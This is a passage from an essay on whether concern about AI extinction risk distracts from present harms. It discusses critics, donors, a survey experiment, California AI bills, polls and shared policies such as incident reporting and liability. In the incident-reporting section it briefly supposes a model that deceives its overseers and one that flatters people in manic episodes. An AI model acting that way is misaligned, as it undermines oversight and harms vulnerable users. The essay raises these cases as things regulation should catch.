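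Brennan is partly right. If AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone within 30 years, even people who care nothing for distant generations should worry about it. But philosophy also matters, particularly when the chance of extinction is small. Even if Crary and Ord agreed on every probability, Ord would still have a reason to rank dangers by their chance of ending humanity's future, and Crary would still think a famine is urgent whether or not it threatens that future.

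### Becker and the problems technology can't solve

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks the hopes for both AI and space settlement. *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review by the astronomer Ćirković (2026), quotes him as arguing that most of humanity's greatest problems are social ones, "requiring social solutions", and that more energy, technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve them.

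Ćirković responds by quoting the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who described technology as "the active human interface with the material world". He argues that social solutions are also technology under that definition. But this makes the term so broad that his argument no longer answers Becker. Becker's point fits Southaven well, because engineers already know how to filter a turbine's exhaust but the residents lack the power to make xAI do it.

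Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible and then demanding regulation to stop companies from developing it. The two positions are consistent, because companies can do harm by trying to build something impossible. But Becker's dismissal of the danger from the machines themselves depends on superintelligence being impossible, and recent progress makes confidence about what AI will never do look unwise. The 2023 reply to the pause letter has the same weakness where it describes "powerful digital minds" as imaginary.

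Ćirković's better argument is that every other hope for the future, including Becker's, depends on humanity surviving. This justifies spending something on survival, but it doesn't determine how much, since people also need clean air in the meantime.

### Whose money was it?

Longtermist causes have attracted large donations. According to Public Seminar, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $650 million in 2021, and Musk has given it $14 million. Crary complains that such donors can decide what counts as a public priority without answering to the public, and that tax exemptions for large charities cost the treasury money that voters could have directed elsewhere.

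That is a good objection to large-scale philanthropy in general, and it applies equally to a billionaire who funds bed nets. To show that long-run causes take money from present ones, critics would have to know what the donors would have done otherwise. Buterin, at least, funded both kinds of cause, since that same year he gave cryptocurrency worth about a billion dollars on paper to Covid relief in India. Brennan adds that large funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divide their money between causes, partly because the best opportunities in any one field run out.

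A foundation that moves $10 million from asthma clinics to AI safety still has $10 million less for asthma clinics, however sensible its reasons. But the Future of Life Institute's windfall looks small beside investment in the industry. Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the total for the year before. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that boom than the one some critics give, which is that fear of extinction fed it by making AI seem all-powerful.

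### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the pause letter's focus on "hypothetical and long-term risks" distracted from the regulation needed immediately (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments to test whether worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

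The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

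The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the critics were right that concern for the far future draws attention from present harms, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| How the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
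|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every outcome. The rise of 0.18, which is in the opposite direction, is the only change in the table that was significant after correction. In the June experiment, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

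This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias. But participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has been reading them for years. Participants could also rate every danger as very worrying, without having to choose between them. Someone might rate both dangers at eight out of ten and still spend nine of every ten hours of AI policy work on extinction.

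Legislators and editors do have to divide their time among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A survey experiment can't settle that question, because its participants don't set budgets or vote in parliament. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

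### Bills, summits and polls

Fear of catastrophe has influenced governments. Thorstad lists the summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest models would overlook smaller, specialised ones that could be just as harmful. He also signed several bills that year on present problems such as deepfakes, and Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians have not lost interest in such problems.

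California's record in 2025 is better evidence, because the legislature passed both kinds of law in a single session. On 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires the makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

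This doesn't rule out distraction. The chatbot law might have come a year earlier, or been stricter, if nobody had spent 2024 arguing about SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues have the same problem when they cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations, since that funding might have grown faster without a rival cause. They concede that some distraction is possible, and the evidence doesn't show how much, if any, there was.

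By the autumn of 2026, existential risk from AI had become a common worry. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

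People might want AI to slow down because they fear extinction, because a chatbot harmed their child, or because of a data centre down the road. Neither result shows that they see these concerns as competing, since neither question asked them to choose. A pollster could find out by asking them to divide a fixed budget among the concerns. Eight states sued OpenAI over harm to users in the same month as the AP-NORC poll, so widespread fear for humanity's survival had evidently not stopped state officials from acting to protect teenagers.

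### Rules that would protect both

In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for people focused on short-term and long-term AI risks to cooperate. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons without trying to settle the underlying dispute, as a believer and an atheist might both vote for a hospital. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 that the quarrel between the two groups could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged, and that people should assess a particular risk separately from the politics surrounding it.

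Some people in this debate have argued for attention to both present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the pause letter cited, told Reuters that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to make existential risks worse. She and Bucknall hoped in a 2022 paper that this link would connect two fields that had seemed separate. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related case for anticipatory ethics, which means working out the moral problems of systems likely to arrive soon instead of waiting for them to hurt somebody.

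Incident reporting is a good candidate for joint work. If companies had to report serious failures to a public body, its staff might notice that one model flatters people in manic episodes or that another deceives its overseers. But much depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 mostly concerns catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so a single user's suicide would not normally count. A wider definition would help the families suing OpenAI and give safety researchers many more cases to learn from.

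Liability would also serve both aims, up to a point. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its models more carefully before release, and some of those tests will catch faults that could be much more dangerous in a stronger system. Liability can't deter human extinction in the usual way, because nobody would be left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages in cases where a smaller harm could easily have been catastrophic. The award would go to someone who was hurt, and its size would reflect the danger to everyone else.

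### Where the aims conflict

Other measures reduce either present harms or existential risk but do little or nothing about the other. Removing biased and abusive text from training data may protect people from discrimination, but Swoboda and colleagues observe that it might do nothing about existential risk. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could keep it from terrorists but would not help patients it misdiagnoses. If a regulator has 20 inspectors and assigns 15 to test whether new models could help people make biological weapons, only five remain for chatbots, hiring software and police face matching.

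The two aims sometimes conflict. Quicker approval for clean power would help a data centre's neighbours, but it could also speed up the training of systems that longtermists fear. Expensive safety rules might reduce the chance of catastrophe but leave the market to a few giant companies, and *Stochastic Parrots* treats that concentration of power as a harm already under way. Exempting small firms would reduce the concentration, but it would make AI less safe if one of those firms built something dangerous.

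People can care about both present harms and the far future, but the two still compete for limited time. When a legislature has one afternoon left for AI, somebody has to decide whether it hears from a biosecurity expert or from Krystal Polk, and a longtermist who says that both matter has not yet said which of them should get the time.
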